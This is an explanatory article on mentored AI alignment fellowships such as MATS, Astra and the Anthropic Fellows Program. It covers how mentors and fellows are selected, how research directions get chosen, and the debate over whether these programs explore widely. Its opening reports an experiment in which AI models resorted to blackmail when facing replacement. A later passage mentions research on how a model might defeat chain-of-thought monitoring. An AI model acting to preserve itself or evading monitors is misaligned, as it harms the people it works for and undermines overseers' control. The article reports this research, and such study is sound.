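# Mentored alignment fellowships as testbeds for new research directions

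## What a mentored alignment fellowship is

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that their developers and users intend, and of noticing when they do not. In one alignment experiment, fellows at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, placed 16 leading AI models in simulated companies, where each model could read sensitive information and send emails on its own. Models from several developers resorted to harmful acts, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or when their goals conflicted with the company's. Anthropic does not require its fellows to have a doctorate, published papers or earlier experience in machine learning.

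A mentored alignment fellowship is a paid, fixed-term program in which a cohort of newer researchers does alignment research under experienced mentors. The best known are MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), the Astra Fellowship at Constellation (a research center in Berkeley), and the Anthropic Fellows Program. None of them requires previous work on AI safety.

### One fellow's path

A fellow in the summer 2026 MATS cohort applied by January 18 and went through reference checks, work tests and interviews until March. According to the timetable MATS published, the fellow had an offer and the name of a likely mentor by early April. MATS places each fellow in a stream, which consists of one mentor or a small group of mentors and the fellows they supervise.

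This fellow's stream is the "megastream", a coalition of mentors who run experiments on language models. In the first week, Anthropic holds a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research (a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems) and other organizations pitch projects they would like to see done. Fellows can pitch ideas too. They then have about a week to try projects before they submit their preferences. From the second week, each fellow has an assigned project, and the person who pitched it becomes the primary mentor and the main decision-maker on its milestones. According to MATS, other streams work differently. The mentors of one cybersecurity stream assign the direction, while a mentor in the mathematical theory of agents discusses topics with fellows and aims to settle on one by week two.

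After that, the fellow does research full-time. The fellow meets the mentor for at least an hour a week and also sees a research manager, a MATS employee who tracks progress and helps when a project stalls. Midway through, the fellow submits a written research plan. At the end, the fellow presents a poster of the results at a symposium attended by other AI safety researchers.

The extension phase begins about two weeks later and provides 6 to 12 more months of funded work for fellows who apply and are accepted. MATS bases its decisions on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's milestones. In recent cohorts, roughly 80% of applicants were accepted, and about 75% of all fellows continued. MATS estimates that about 60% of fellows' total time in the program falls in this phase. A "three-month project" at MATS is therefore often the first third, or the first fifth,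 of a longer project, and a paper that carries the program's name may be the result of a year of work.

### The three programs

MATS started in late 2021 and is now an independent nonprofit. It describes itself as "dedicated to solving the talent pipeline bottleneck" in alignment and security research. About 631 people had taken part by autumn 2026, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. The summer 2026 cohort was its largest, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and that year MATS added a ten-week autumn program, bringing it to three cohorts a year. MATS has seven tracks, which cover governance, biosecurity and founding new organizations as well as machine-learning experiments, so not all fellows work on technical projects.

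Constellation ran its first Astra cohort in early 2024. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* says the program aims to accelerate "AI safety research and talent", and that Constellation hopes more fellows will move into influential jobs and some will start initiatives on "urgent but neglected problems". It doesn't give the size of a cohort, but it lists 11 mentors for empirical research and 34 for strategy and governance, which suggests that much of what Astra fellows do is policy analysis and forecasting. According to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, fellows in that stream hear project pitches from their host organization and choose a project with their mentors.

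The Anthropic Fellows Program began as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, planned to start in March 2025. Anthropic said at the time that it wanted to bring more people into safety research, and that it had found from earlier collaborations that supporting newcomers could "speed up progress towards our AI safety priorities". The program now lasts four months and has taken more than 200 fellows. They work on questions that fit Anthropic's overall research priorities, starting from ideas that its mentors pitch. For the January 2027 intake, USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* lists tracks in subjects such as reinforcement learning and the performance of machine-learning systems, as well as safety and security.

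These are the terms that MATS, Constellation and Anthropic advertised for their latest cohorts:

| | MATS | Astra (empirical stream) | Anthropic Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | January 19 to April 10, 2027 | September 2026 to February 2027 | From January 2027 |
| Length | 12 weeks | 5 months | 4 months |
| Stipend | $6,400 a month | $8,400 a month | Stated in the job listing |
| Compute budget | Up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks, $8,000 on others | Up to $15,000 a month | About $15,000 a month |
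| Main location | Berkeley and London | Berkeley, with a hub in London | Varies |
| Further funding | 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month | Help with jobs and new organizations | Some fellows join the staff |

These costs matter to any claim that fellowships are a cheap way to try things. On these terms, a technical project costs at most about $67,000 in stipend and compute at MATS and about $117,000 at Astra, excluding housing, staff and mentors' time. Costs have been rising. For summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 compute budget, or about $3.2 million for the cohort of 120.

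The three programs are also less separate than they look in the table. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research mentors for Astra and pitches projects in the MATS megastream. Constellation lists three of Astra's empirical mentors, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, as taking part through their own companies' fellowships, which Constellation helps run. If the same few dozen people propose projects in several programs, adding a program does not add a new set of judgments about what is worth trying.

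### Related programs

OpenAI (2026) announced an equivalent program, a pilot Safety Fellowship to run from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027, with OpenAI mentors and desks at Constellation. Fellows receive a stipend and credits for OpenAI's models, but no access to its internal systems. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce something substantial, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset.

Google DeepMind does not appear to have a dedicated safety fellowship. THE Journal's *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research* (2026) mentions only general student-researcher and fellowship programs at Google and DeepMind. DeepMind's safety researchers do mentor through other programs. Victoria Krakovna, for example, supervises MATS fellows in London and offers them a list of projects to choose from. The company also funds outside research through grants. Its *Investing in multi-agent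 AI safety research* (2026) announced a joint funding call with several other funders, worth up to $10 million, for research on the safety of many AI systems acting together.

Unlike fellows in a mentored program, residents in the MATS Residency, which takes its first winter intake in early 2027, bring their own research agenda and have no supervising mentor. They have advisors, whom MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk* calls "a resource, not a line of oversight". The residency takes up to 30 people a year for posts that last 6 to 24 months and pay $155,000 to $285,000 a year, with no preset cap on compute. MATS wants experienced researchers, including people who "can't find an obvious home for their research program", as MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* puts it. One of the three tracks, Incubation, is only for founding new agendas or organizations,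 and MATS says it is the wrong place for anyone who hopes to join or extend an existing agenda.

Three smaller or looser programs are useful for comparison. SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, is a part-time, remote program that pairs newcomers with mentors for three months. It offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026. Its host, the nonprofit Kairos, counted 309 participants on 80 projects in autumn 2025, or about four per project. Pivotal is closer to MATS in form. Häberli, Tilman and colleagues (2026), in *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*, describe nine weeks in person in London, with up to six more months for strong projects. Pivotal covers governance as well as technical safety and reached its seventh cohort in February 2026. AI Safety Camp is an online, part-time program in which people propose projects and others then apply to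 join their teams. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists the latest window for team applications as November 13 to 29, 2026.

### What it would mean to be a testbed

Engineers use a testbed to try out components before committing to them. A fellowship could do the same for research directions, which are lines of work with their own question and method that could each occupy several projects and people. For this to work, the cohort's projects would have to cover many directions, including some that attract little money or staff. Each project would have to be a probe, meaning a small, cheap project whose result should change how much anyone invests in the direction. And a funder, company or mentor with money or researchers to assign would have to act on the results.

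A program can fall short at any of these points. A hundred projects cover little ground if they are spread over only five agendas. A project is not a probe if its outcome would not change anyone's plans, even if it leads to a good paper. A clear negative result can't guide other researchers if the fellow never shares it.

The extension phase gives some projects more money after a short trial, but MATS awards it based on a judgment of the fellow, not the project's results. It offers extensions to fellows who "demonstrate strong research potential", so a gifted fellow with a failing idea could well get one and change topic. MATS also accepts four in five extension applicants, so the process cannot be cutting off many directions.

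Fellowships also serve two other aims, which programs state more openly. One is to train people, with the main product being a researcher who can go on to a job or found an organization. The other is to get the mentor's work done. SPAR mentions both in its invitation to mentors, saying that participants gain experience and guidance and that "mentors get assistance with their projects". Anthropic also combined them when it first announced its fellowship. None of MATS, Constellation or Anthropic lists trying out many directions to learn which deserve more investment as a purpose of its fellowship. The closest is MATS's list of research agendas that its fellows "have helped develop", but this is a claim about results, not a stated purpose.

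A single project can do well on one aim and badly on another. Suppose a fellow spends three months on a new method for detecting deception in a model and shows convincingly that it does not work. The project succeeds as a probe if people then stop investing in the method. The fellow has probably learned a good deal, but the mentor, who needed a working detector, has gained little from a dozen meetings. If the fellow instead repeats a known experiment on a newer model and gets the expected answer, the mentor has a result to publish and the fellow has a first paper, but hardly anyone has learned which research to fund next.

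A fellowship's aims also influence the choice of project. Anthropic's pilot aimed for every fellow to finish with a paper as first or joint first author. This goal is sensible for training, and it favors projects likely to yield a paper within a few months.

### How to tell a new direction from an old one

Disputes about whether fellowships explore are often about what counts as new. Hindsight makes this harder to judge, because a successful paper can seem to be the origin of an older idea. A fair test uses only what was public on the day the fellow's project started, and it has three classes.

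1. A new direction: nobody had yet published the question along with a way to study it.
2. The first empirical test of an idea already stated: somebody had set the idea out, perhaps in a theoretical paper or a blog post, but nobody had published an experiment on it.
3. An extension of an established direction: the direction already had published results and several researchers.

In chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, a person or a second AI system reads a model's written reasoning to catch it planning something harmful. One MATS stream for summer 2026 offered projects on how well such monitoring works and how a model might defeat it. Several groups had already published on the subject, so a fellow who took one of these projects was extending an established direction, however clever the experiment. A fellow who built the first experiment on a failure that an essay had only predicted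 would belong in the second class. A fellow who found an unexplained behavior in a model and worked out both a question about it and a method for answering it would open a new direction.

A follow-up to the only published experiment in a direction is a borderline extension, because it is not the first test but the direction is hardly established. It should carry less weight as evidence for either side.

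The test applies regardless of who had the idea, so a mentor's unpublished hunch counts as a new direction when a fellow takes it up, even if the fellow chose nothing about it. The test does not measure value, since an extension can settle an urgent question and a new direction can waste three months. A fellowship can also be a testbed without every project being a new direction. Ideas that someone has written down but nobody has tried are obvious candidates for a probe, because the thinking is already done and they only need someone with twelve weeks to run the experiment.

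## How programs choose mentors and fellows

A program makes most of its choices about research when it chooses its mentors. Fellows work on projects that their mentors propose or approve, so a direction that no mentor cares about is unlikely to be tried, however many fellows the program takes.

### How MATS picks mentors

87 researchers applied to be MATS mentors for winter 2024–25. They wanted 223 fellows in total, and MATS expected to take 80. MATS staff are not experts in every branch of safety research, so they delegate much of the selection to people who are. In *MATS mentor selection*, Daniel Filan and Ryan Kidd call this a "chain of trust", in which MATS picks advisors, advisors pick mentors, mentors pick fellows, and fellows often pick their projects. MATS staff oversee every step.

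The chain began with a list of about 100 possible advisors. MATS cut the list to about 30, invited all of them, and got the 12 who were available. They came from safety nonprofits, safety teams at AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmakers. Most of them worked in more than one field:

- Six worked on control or red-teaming, which means keeping untrustworthy models from doing damage and attacking systems to find their weak points.
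- Six worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.
- Five worked on evaluations or demonstrations of dangerous behavior.
- Five worked on governance, national security or information security.
- Three worked on scalable oversight, which is about supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check.
- Three worked on cooperative AI, value alignment or agent foundations. Only one of them worked on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what an agent is and how an ideal one would behave.

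Advisors mostly rated applicants whose research was close to their own. For each applicant, an advisor could give an overall score from 1 to 10, a minimum and an ideal number of fellows, a confidence level, and written notes, and could declare any conflict of interest. The median applicant got four reviews, and everyone got at least three except one late applicant, who got one.

MATS relied mainly on the average score and, as a rule of thumb, accepted applicants who averaged 7 or more. It also accepted some who averaged between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse, partly because staff suspected that their sample of advisors was still biased. For certain neglected areas, staff paid special attention to specialist advisors.

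MATS made a few decisions outside these rules. It accepted one person who came forward after the list was nearly final, because they were very prominent in the field. Some mentors then took fewer fellows than MATS had offered them, so the staff gave the spare places to other mentors and added a few from the waiting list. They finished with 77 fellows under 38 mentors.

A year earlier, in winter 2023–24, the MATS executive team chose the mentors itself. It considered how much an agenda would reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts thought of it, how much the field would learn from exploring it, and what the mentor would do without MATS. Under the newer system, an advisor gives one overall score, with no separate score for exploration. The value of exploration affects selection mainly when staff use their discretion over applicants who score between 5 and 7.

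MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022, about 44% in winter 2024–25, and 27% for winter 2026. A lower rate probably means better mentors on average, but it also means that someone with an unusual research agenda has to outscore more people with familiar ones.

### How averaging treats a divisive applicant

Suppose four advisors rate one applicant 10, 9, 4 and 4, for an average of 6.75, and all four rate another applicant 7. Under the rule of thumb, the second applicant gets in. The first gets in only if MATS staff decide to make room, even though two advisors thought that applicant was among the best they had seen and none thought so of the second.

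A single enthusiastic advisor has even less influence. If one advisor gives a 10, the other three must average 6 for the applicant to reach an average of 7. If the other three each give a 3, the average is 4.75, which is below even the range in which MATS uses its discretion.

A mentor applicant whom four advisors all rate 7 is a sensible choice for a program that aims to train people, since the fellows are unlikely to end up with a hopeless project. If the program is meant to test new research directions, it has more reason to choose an applicant whom some advisors rate 10 and others rate 4, because advisors who disagree have more to learn from a trial than advisors who already agree.

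This argument depends on why the advisors disagree. Two advisors might give a 4 because they doubt that the research will work, and a project could then show who is right. But no experiment would settle the disagreement if they gave a 4 because they know that the applicant neglects junior colleagues, or because they misread the form. The average score is the same in each case, but a program could distinguish the cases by reading the advisors' notes, which MATS did for borderline applicants.

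Filan and Kidd say that MATS also took raters' confidence into account, but they give no formula. If confident ratings counted double, the divisive applicant would average 7.67 and get in comfortably if the two enthusiasts were the confident ones, but would average only 5.83 if the two skeptics were.

A program that wanted to explore more could reserve a few places for the applicants with the highest rating from any one advisor, regardless of the other advisors' ratings. This would admit more bad ideas and allow one advisor to admit a friend. The discretionary band at MATS is a more cautious way to get a similar effect. Filan and Kidd do not say how many of the 38 mentors came from that band, though the number would be a good measure of how open the procedure is to disputed ideas.

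### Which fields gained places

MATS sorted its mentors into five tracks. The "AI agency" track covers theoretical work on ideal agents, cooperation between agents, and how an AI system could learn values. The acceptance rates below are calculated from Filan and Kidd's counts for winter 2024–25.

| Track | Applicants | Accepted mentors | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 (21%) | 11 (29%) | 61% |
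| Evaluations | 14 (16%) | 8 (21%) | 57% |
| Governance and strategy | 15 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 40% |
| AI agency | 15 (17%) | 6 (16%) | 40% |
| Interpretability | 24 (28%) | 7 (18%) | 29% |

Interpretability had the most applicants and the lowest acceptance rate. Half the panel worked on interpretability, so a shortage of sympathetic advisors can't explain this. A more likely cause is that MATS wanted to make the subject less dominant, as it said after 52% of the fellows' presentations in the winter 2023–24 cohort featured it. Cutting back on a field that takes up half the projects is a way of managing the cohort as a portfolio.

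The places went to oversight and control and to evaluations, both of which had many advisors on the panel. Theory's share of places roughly matched its share of applicants, even though only one advisor came from agent foundations. So the panel doesn't seem to have reduced theory's share, at least in this cohort.

Tracks are a coarse measure, though, because a mentor with an untested idea about control and a mentor finishing a fifth paper on a known method both count as "oversight and control". The shares also leave out anyone who didn't apply because they expected a rejection.

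### Whether outsiders can check the choices

When MATS first described its system, it kept the advisors' names private. A reader commented that the aggregate figures were nearly useless for an audit, because knowing that six advisors worked on control reveals little about their judgment. The reader argued that a list of names would create "concrete points of accountability". MATS replied that it had promised not to name advisors without their consent, and that anonymity let them rate people honestly, as it does in peer review. The reader answered that anonymous peer review is a recent invention without a great record, and suggested that advisors could choose to go public.

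MATS later named ten of the twelve advisors on its original panel. The other two asked to stay anonymous. The ten include Ethan Perez of Anthropic, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. All ten advised MATS again for summer 2025, when 115 people applied to mentor. MATS also added five advisors that summer, including Caspar Oesterheld and Jesse Clifton, who work on cooperation between AI systems, a subject that few of the original panel covered.

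Several of the advisors MATS used lead established research directions, and some mentor MATS fellows themselves. MATS required advisors to declare conflicts of interest and ignored any ratings they gave themselves. This stops advisors from raising their own scores, but an advisor can still sincerely believe that their own approach is the most promising and rate competing approaches lower. In a field this small, it would be hard to find knowledgeable advisors with no stake in the outcome.

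Outsiders still can't check individual decisions because the ratings are private. MATS could publish the spread of scores for accepted and rejected applicants without naming anyone. That would show how often it accepted applicants whose raters disagreed about them.

For Astra, Constellation lists the mentors by name, so anyone can look up their work and see which directions the program supports. The list doesn't show how many people Constellation considered or how it compared them. Anthropic filters agendas partly by its own research priorities, while MATS uses an advisory panel. An agenda that Anthropic sees no use for would probably have a better chance at MATS, where one of a dozen advisors from different organizations might argue for it.

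### How MATS picks fellows

Until recently, each MATS stream reviewed its own applicants. MATS introduced some central review for the cohort before summer 2026, and full central review for the summer cohort. The figures on how this worked come from *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis site dated May 10 that makes recommendations for the next round. Its author appears to have had access to MATS's application records. The figures deserve some caution because the site is unsigned and some of them conflict.

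About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026. A language model first screened out applicants who were clearly below a minimum standard. Language models then scored the remaining applications against written rubrics, and about 600 people advanced to the mentor stage. There they applied to particular streams, and each stream ranked its own applicants. MATS made about 120 offers, roughly one for every 18 applicants, and put about 63 more on a waiting list. The 600 figure is doubtful because *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, on the same site, reports 791 people at the mentor stage on the empirical track alone.

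On that track, which covers experimental work, the cut depended on a composite score. *Are the composite weights right?* gives the formula:

score = 0.50 × (research skills × relevance) + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution is 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics. The relevance multiplier depends on how well an applicant's research experience matches the streams they applied to. It is 1.0 for a direct match, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience.

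For example, if every part is scored from 0 to 100, two applicants who both score 80 for technical execution and 80 for soft skills get 40 points each from those parts. The insider scores 60 for research in the stream's own field, which adds 30 points for a total of 70. The outsider scores 90 for research in a distant field, but the multiplier reduces this to 54, which adds 27 points for a total of 67. The insider ranks higher despite the weaker research score, and the outsider would need a perfect 100 for research just to tie.

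The total score therefore depends heavily on how the grader labels someone's background. If the grader called the same outsider's experience "adjacent", the total would rise from 67 to about 78. The outsider would need another 32 points in technical execution to gain that much from it alone, which is impossible for someone who already has 80.

A practical reason for the discount is that a biologist who has to learn how to train a model will finish less research in twelve weeks than someone who already knows how. But people from distant fields are also likely to bring methods that alignment research lacks. The multiplier depends on the chosen streams, so a physicist isn't penalized if some mentor does closely related work. It most disadvantages people whose experience no current mentor shares, so the choice of mentors also affects which fellows are chosen.

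MATS set these weights by judgment. The site's author later tested them on 480 applicants who had reached the mentor stage, 65 of whom had been ranked by at least one stream. If you pick one ranked and one unranked applicant at random, the ranked one has the higher official score about 67% of the time. Weights fitted to the data raise this to 71%. The fitted weights are 57% for research skills, 23% for mathematics and zero for machine-learning engineering. No other multipliers did noticeably better than the existing ones, which the author called "essentially optimal".

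The test measured how well the score predicts which applicants mentors want, so it can't show whether people from distant fields do worse research once they arrive. The author also tried only multipliers between 0.4 and 0.7 for experience in distant fields, and never tested the score without a discount.

The central score also screens applicants the same way for mentors who want different things. Interpretability streams favored mathematics and research skills, according to the same analysis, while control and oversight streams favored software engineering and soft skills. A mentor with unusual tastes could read every application to their stream under the old system, but now sees only the people who passed a shared test. This may matter little, because even among those who reached the mentor stage, streams almost never ranked the people with the lowest scores.

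Connections also mattered. Among kinds of reference, one from someone at an AI safety organization most strongly predicted that a stream would rank the applicant.

### How well applications predict performance

After each cohort, mentors rate their fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to the mission. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares these ratings with what MATS knew about the fellows when they applied. The application data accounted for 8% of the variation in ratings (R² = 0.08) in one cohort of 57 fellows, 34% in another of 67, and 26% in a third of 55.

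According to the site's summary, application data explain "at most ~25%" of the variation, but the 0.34 listed beside it contradicts this. The accurate range is 8% to 34%. Even these figures may be too high, because a regression with several predictors and about 60 people will fit some of the noise. On the other hand, only people whom MATS admitted have ratings, so if the application process had already removed the weakest candidates, the data would look less useful than they were.

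The coding test did especially badly. In three cohorts it predicted who got in but had almost no relation to how mentors later rated those fellows. The author recommended that MATS drop the test or give it less weight, and called any fine ranking of the top fifth of applicants "largely guesswork".

None of the four marks in the ratings measures originality or the ability to find a question nobody had asked, though these matter most for a testbed. The marks were also so closely correlated that a single overall impression accounted for 60–70% of their variation. Even if MATS could predict the ratings perfectly, it would select fellows who please their mentors, and some of them might never have an original idea.

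The selection process includes one test of judgment about research directions. Many of the empirical streams asked applicants to assess an imaginary line of research, and 393 people took this test. Streams ranked 47% of those who exceeded expectations and 12% of those who fell below them. The results barely correlated with the composite score (0.03), so the two seem to measure different things. Because the composite score comes first, MATS turns away many applicants before anyone has tested their research judgment. As of May 2026, the cohort had not yet received its ratings, so nobody knew whether the test predicts good research.

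If predictions are this weak, a program should lose little by giving some places to outsiders who narrowly miss the cut. MATS would lose some expected quality by its own measure, but that measure explains at most a third of later ratings.

### Whether experts can recognize a good direction

The chain of trust depends on experienced researchers being able to tell a good direction from a bad one before anyone has tried it. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), an Anthropic fellow and two Anthropic researchers, collected some of the best evidence on this while building a test for AI models. For their paper, *TASTE*, they recruited ten safety researchers from MATS and Constellation, each with between six months and four years of experience in the field.

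The team started from 93 proposals presented in the Anthropic Fellows Program. It derived research questions from these proposals and used 45 of those questions to generate 135 new proposals with Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers independently scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team measured agreement by checking how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair.

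Before any discussion, they agreed 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Discussion did not improve agreement overall, which was 49% afterward. Agreement rose to 68% only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where the researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. When Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points between the scores, and compared proposals across different questions, the final set had 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%. A stricter counting method gave 83% but covered only 50 of those pairs.

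Researchers can agree on which proposal is better when the difference is large and they feel sure of it, but most choices between proposals did not meet both conditions.

A rough calculation shows why this matters for a panel of four reviewers, the median at MATS. If scores follow a bell curve, 53% agreement implies a correlation of about 0.1 between any two reviewers. Opinions that reviewers share would then explain only about 30% of the variation in a four-person average, and the rest would depend on which four people did the reviewing. At 68% agreement, the correlation is about 0.5, and shared opinions explain about 80% of the variation. The difference between an average of 6.75 and one of 7 means almost nothing in the first case and is still too small to rely on in the second.

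MATS's advisors probably do better than 53%. They rate researchers in their own fields, whose past work they often know, whereas the *TASTE* raters read machine-written proposals, sometimes outside their expertise. The raters also had only six minutes per proposal (90 minutes for five questions with three proposals each), which a commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* said was too little to form a considered opinion. Baig and colleagues recommend that raters in future studies stay within their narrower areas of expertise, as MATS's advisors mostly do already.

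The reasons for disagreement are at least as useful as the rates. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model sort the disagreements by cause. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21%, they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one of them didn't know about earlier work.

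How to treat the applicant who scored 10, 9, 4 and 4 depends on why the advisors disagreed. If they disagree about whether a technique will work, that is a good reason to run the project, because the result could settle it. A second reading is enough to fix a misreading, but an experiment usually won't resolve different views about what matters. If MATS's advisors disagree for similar reasons, a fellowship project could resolve about a quarter of their disputes. Filan and Kidd describe no stage where advisors talk to each other, and a short conversation about the most divisive applicants would show which disputes a project could resolve.

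TASTE measures whether experts agree about proposals that nobody carried out, so the experts could agree and still be wrong. The risk of error is greatest with unfamiliar ideas, because experts have the least experience with them.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) offers some evidence in the experts' favor, from AI research in general. It compares more than 90,000 machine-written proposals, based on the literature up to 2025, with papers that people published in 2026. Expert reviewers, who did not know which ideas came from machines, gave the lowest marks to machine ideas that no human paper shared. *IdeaTaste* interprets this as a sign that such ideas were weak rather than overlooked. If that is right, many directions are untried for good reason. But the reviewers judged how likely an idea was to succeed without seeing it tried, and reviewers biased against unfamiliar ideas would have given the same marks.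 An agenda that a mentor has thought about for years also differs from a machine-written proposal.

A program could not yet solve the problem by asking an AI model to choose. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' preferences 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were close to chance. MATS uses language models to score applicants' skills and experience, which is easier than judging a research direction.

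### The resulting spread of topics

All these choices end in a list of projects. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Pranjal Garg (2026) gathered the public lists of projects and streams from MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and tagged each entry by theme. Garg treats every fellowship project as a bet, and the lists together as a record of where the field is betting as it trains its next researchers. The lists are a limited measure because a project that attracts five fellows counts the same as one that attracts none.

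In the winter 2024–25 MATS cohort, 24 of the 77 fellows (31%) worked under mentors in oversight and control, 18 (23%) in interpretability, 17 (22%) in evaluations, 10 (13%) in AI agency and 8 (10%) in governance. The two largest tracks together had just over half the fellows.

MATS accepted few interpretability mentors but gave them about 2.6 fellows each, compared with 1.7 for mentors in AI agency and 1.3 in governance. As a result, interpretability had 18% of the mentors and 23% of the fellows, while AI agency had 16% of the mentors and 13% of the fellows. Part of the gap may reflect how many fellows each mentor wanted, since MATS considered mentors' requests as well as advisors' ratings.

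Streams also got larger. The median fellow shared a mentor with one other fellow in summer 2024 and with two others by winter 2024–25. For the same number of fellows, larger streams mean fewer independent judgments about what to try. The summer 2026 cohort, in contrast, had nearly as many mentors as fellows, although many of those mentors work together in shared streams such as the megastream.

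## The case that fellowships explore widely at low cost

Ryan Kidd has made the fullest case that mentor-led programs are a good way to explore new research directions. He was one of five participants in the MATS pilot, has helped run the program since 2022, and became its chief executive in 2026. He has an obvious stake in the answer, but he has an unusually good view of what fellows work on. Some of his arguments are about training researchers, and they support the case for exploration only with an extra step of reasoning.

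### A spread of bets

Kidd doesn't claim to know which research will make AI safe. In a January 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he said MATS was more like an index fund than a hedge fund. An index fund holds a little of everything instead of trying to pick winners. MATS likewise backs several theories of how research could reduce the risk and tries to have its "thumb in 100 pies". By Kidd's rough figures, the cohort at the time was 27% evaluations, 26% interpretability, 18% oversight and control, 12% agency, 10% governance and 9% security.

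He thinks the AI safety field has too often concentrated on whichever agenda looked best at the time. An agenda can fail or depend on a piece that another group was supposed to supply, so he would rather move resources between directions than rule any out.

MATS staff also deliberately add some long shots through the mentor places they fill at their own discretion. Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that much of MATS's history has been about "boosting marginal agendas". Even if each long shot is small, twenty of them can make up a large part of a portfolio.

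Kidd defends even research that would normally take decades, although he expects human-level AI around 2033. If AI systems can soon do much of the work, they might do those decades of research quickly, and they will get further with directions that people have already started to develop. A fellow who starts work on a slow direction could then be useful even if no human ever finishes it.

### What newcomers would do without a mentor

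A program deserves credit only for research that would not have happened otherwise. Without MATS, Kidd says, junior researchers would get a grant and move to a research hub, "hoping that a mentor responds to their emails". He argues that newcomers need an apprenticeship because experienced researchers know a lot that nobody has written down, and that independent research is a worse option for many of the people MATS rejects. Something like this happened in the summer of 2022, when money was plentiful and many people moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, but by his account very few got jobs.

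Kidd also says that fellows with earlier experience in AI safety generally thought MATS was much better than their other options, or critical for finding collaborators. These fellows got in and chose to attend, so their opinions are weak evidence about what they would have achieved elsewhere.

MATS's selection criteria also make it harder to assess what fellows would have achieved without the program. Kidd told Into AI Safety that MATS picks the people it can turn into research leaders fastest, rather than those for whom the program would make the most difference. The strongest applicants probably have the best alternatives, and Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that with prodigies, MATS's main job is "just to get out of their way". A randomized trial would help, and Kidd has discussed one in which MATS would randomize over applicants for a cohort of 100 or more and measure the program's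 impact after 6 to 18 months.

Even if a trial showed a large benefit, it might not show more exploration, since people without mentors may well try stranger things. MATS has generally refused to take fellows without mentors because it thinks beginners who ignore what experts know tend to be overconfident and repeat the same basic mistakes. It also recognizes the risk that fellows defer to their mentors and the field gets stuck in its existing paradigms. To address both risks, it selects fellows who can absorb a mentor's way of thinking, then encourages them to question it and to argue with their peers. So mentorship should reduce the number of wasted attempts, but it widens the search only if mentors and fellows are willing to try unfamiliar directions.

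### Iterators and Connectors

MATS described three types of researcher in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), after 31 interviews with senior people in the field. A Connector links theories about AI risk to experiments that could test them, and often starts a new line of work. MATS's examples are Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Evan Hubinger. An Iterator advances a line of work through fast, well-chosen experiments, as Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda do. An Amplifier knows enough to do research but contributes mainly by managing people and projects.

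Most teams wanted Iterators. Safety teams at the large AI companies had a backlog of experiments to run and questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. Small organizations had usually formed around one Connector's vision and had little use for a second. When MATS asked about hiring another "big ideas" person, one interviewee said the ideas would have to be really good, since plenty of people had bad ones. Growing organizations, with 10 to 30 employees, wanted Amplifiers even more than Iterators.

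When a lab leader has more ideas than staff to test them, a fellow who can run a sound experiment does more for exploration than one who brings another idea. Kidd told Into AI Safety that the people who run labs have "an overabundance of ideas" and need others to carry them out.

The podcast's host, Jacob Haimes, told Kidd about a friend's objection that programs like MATS are training paralegals when the field is short of lawyers. Kidd replied that an Iterator is more than an engineer who follows instructions. He had been one himself as a doctoral student in quantum physics, forming and testing new hypotheses without inventing a new kind of physics. He added that applicants to Neel Nanda's stream come up with original hypotheses during a ten-hour entrance task. He asked people who dismiss all the current ideas and want radically new ones, "how will you know it when you see it?" An objection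 broad enough to rule out every existing agenda would probably also rule out new ones.

Kidd also thinks that people learn to judge research directions on the job, by repeatedly forming a hypothesis, testing it and finding out whether they were right. He has read a good deal about how to teach this skill and has found no solid method, so he wants fellows to get as much practice as possible. But when he asked Shlegeris how to produce more people like him, Shlegeris suggested reading about game theory, evolutionary biology, history and psychology. Shlegeris's own stream at MATS, however, typically trains Iterators.

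A further problem is that the interviews measured what employers want. A lab with a full list of projects has little reason to hire someone who would start different ones, even if the field needs that person. In John Teichman's follow-up study for MATS, based on 23 interviews in late 2025, organizations still strongly preferred Iterators, but Teichman suggests that training people who set new agendas may have a higher expected value for the field.

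Demand may also change soon. Most of the technical organizations Teichman interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the daily experimental work. Kidd expects AI agents to replace or supplement Iterators, and thinks Connectors may become more common once agents make theoretical ideas easier to test. He has also predicted that Amplifiers will soon be most in demand. If he is right about Iterators, current demand for them is a poor reason to keep training so many. But agents that can run experiments would also let a fellow test more ideas in twelve weeks, which would make a fellowship a better testbed.

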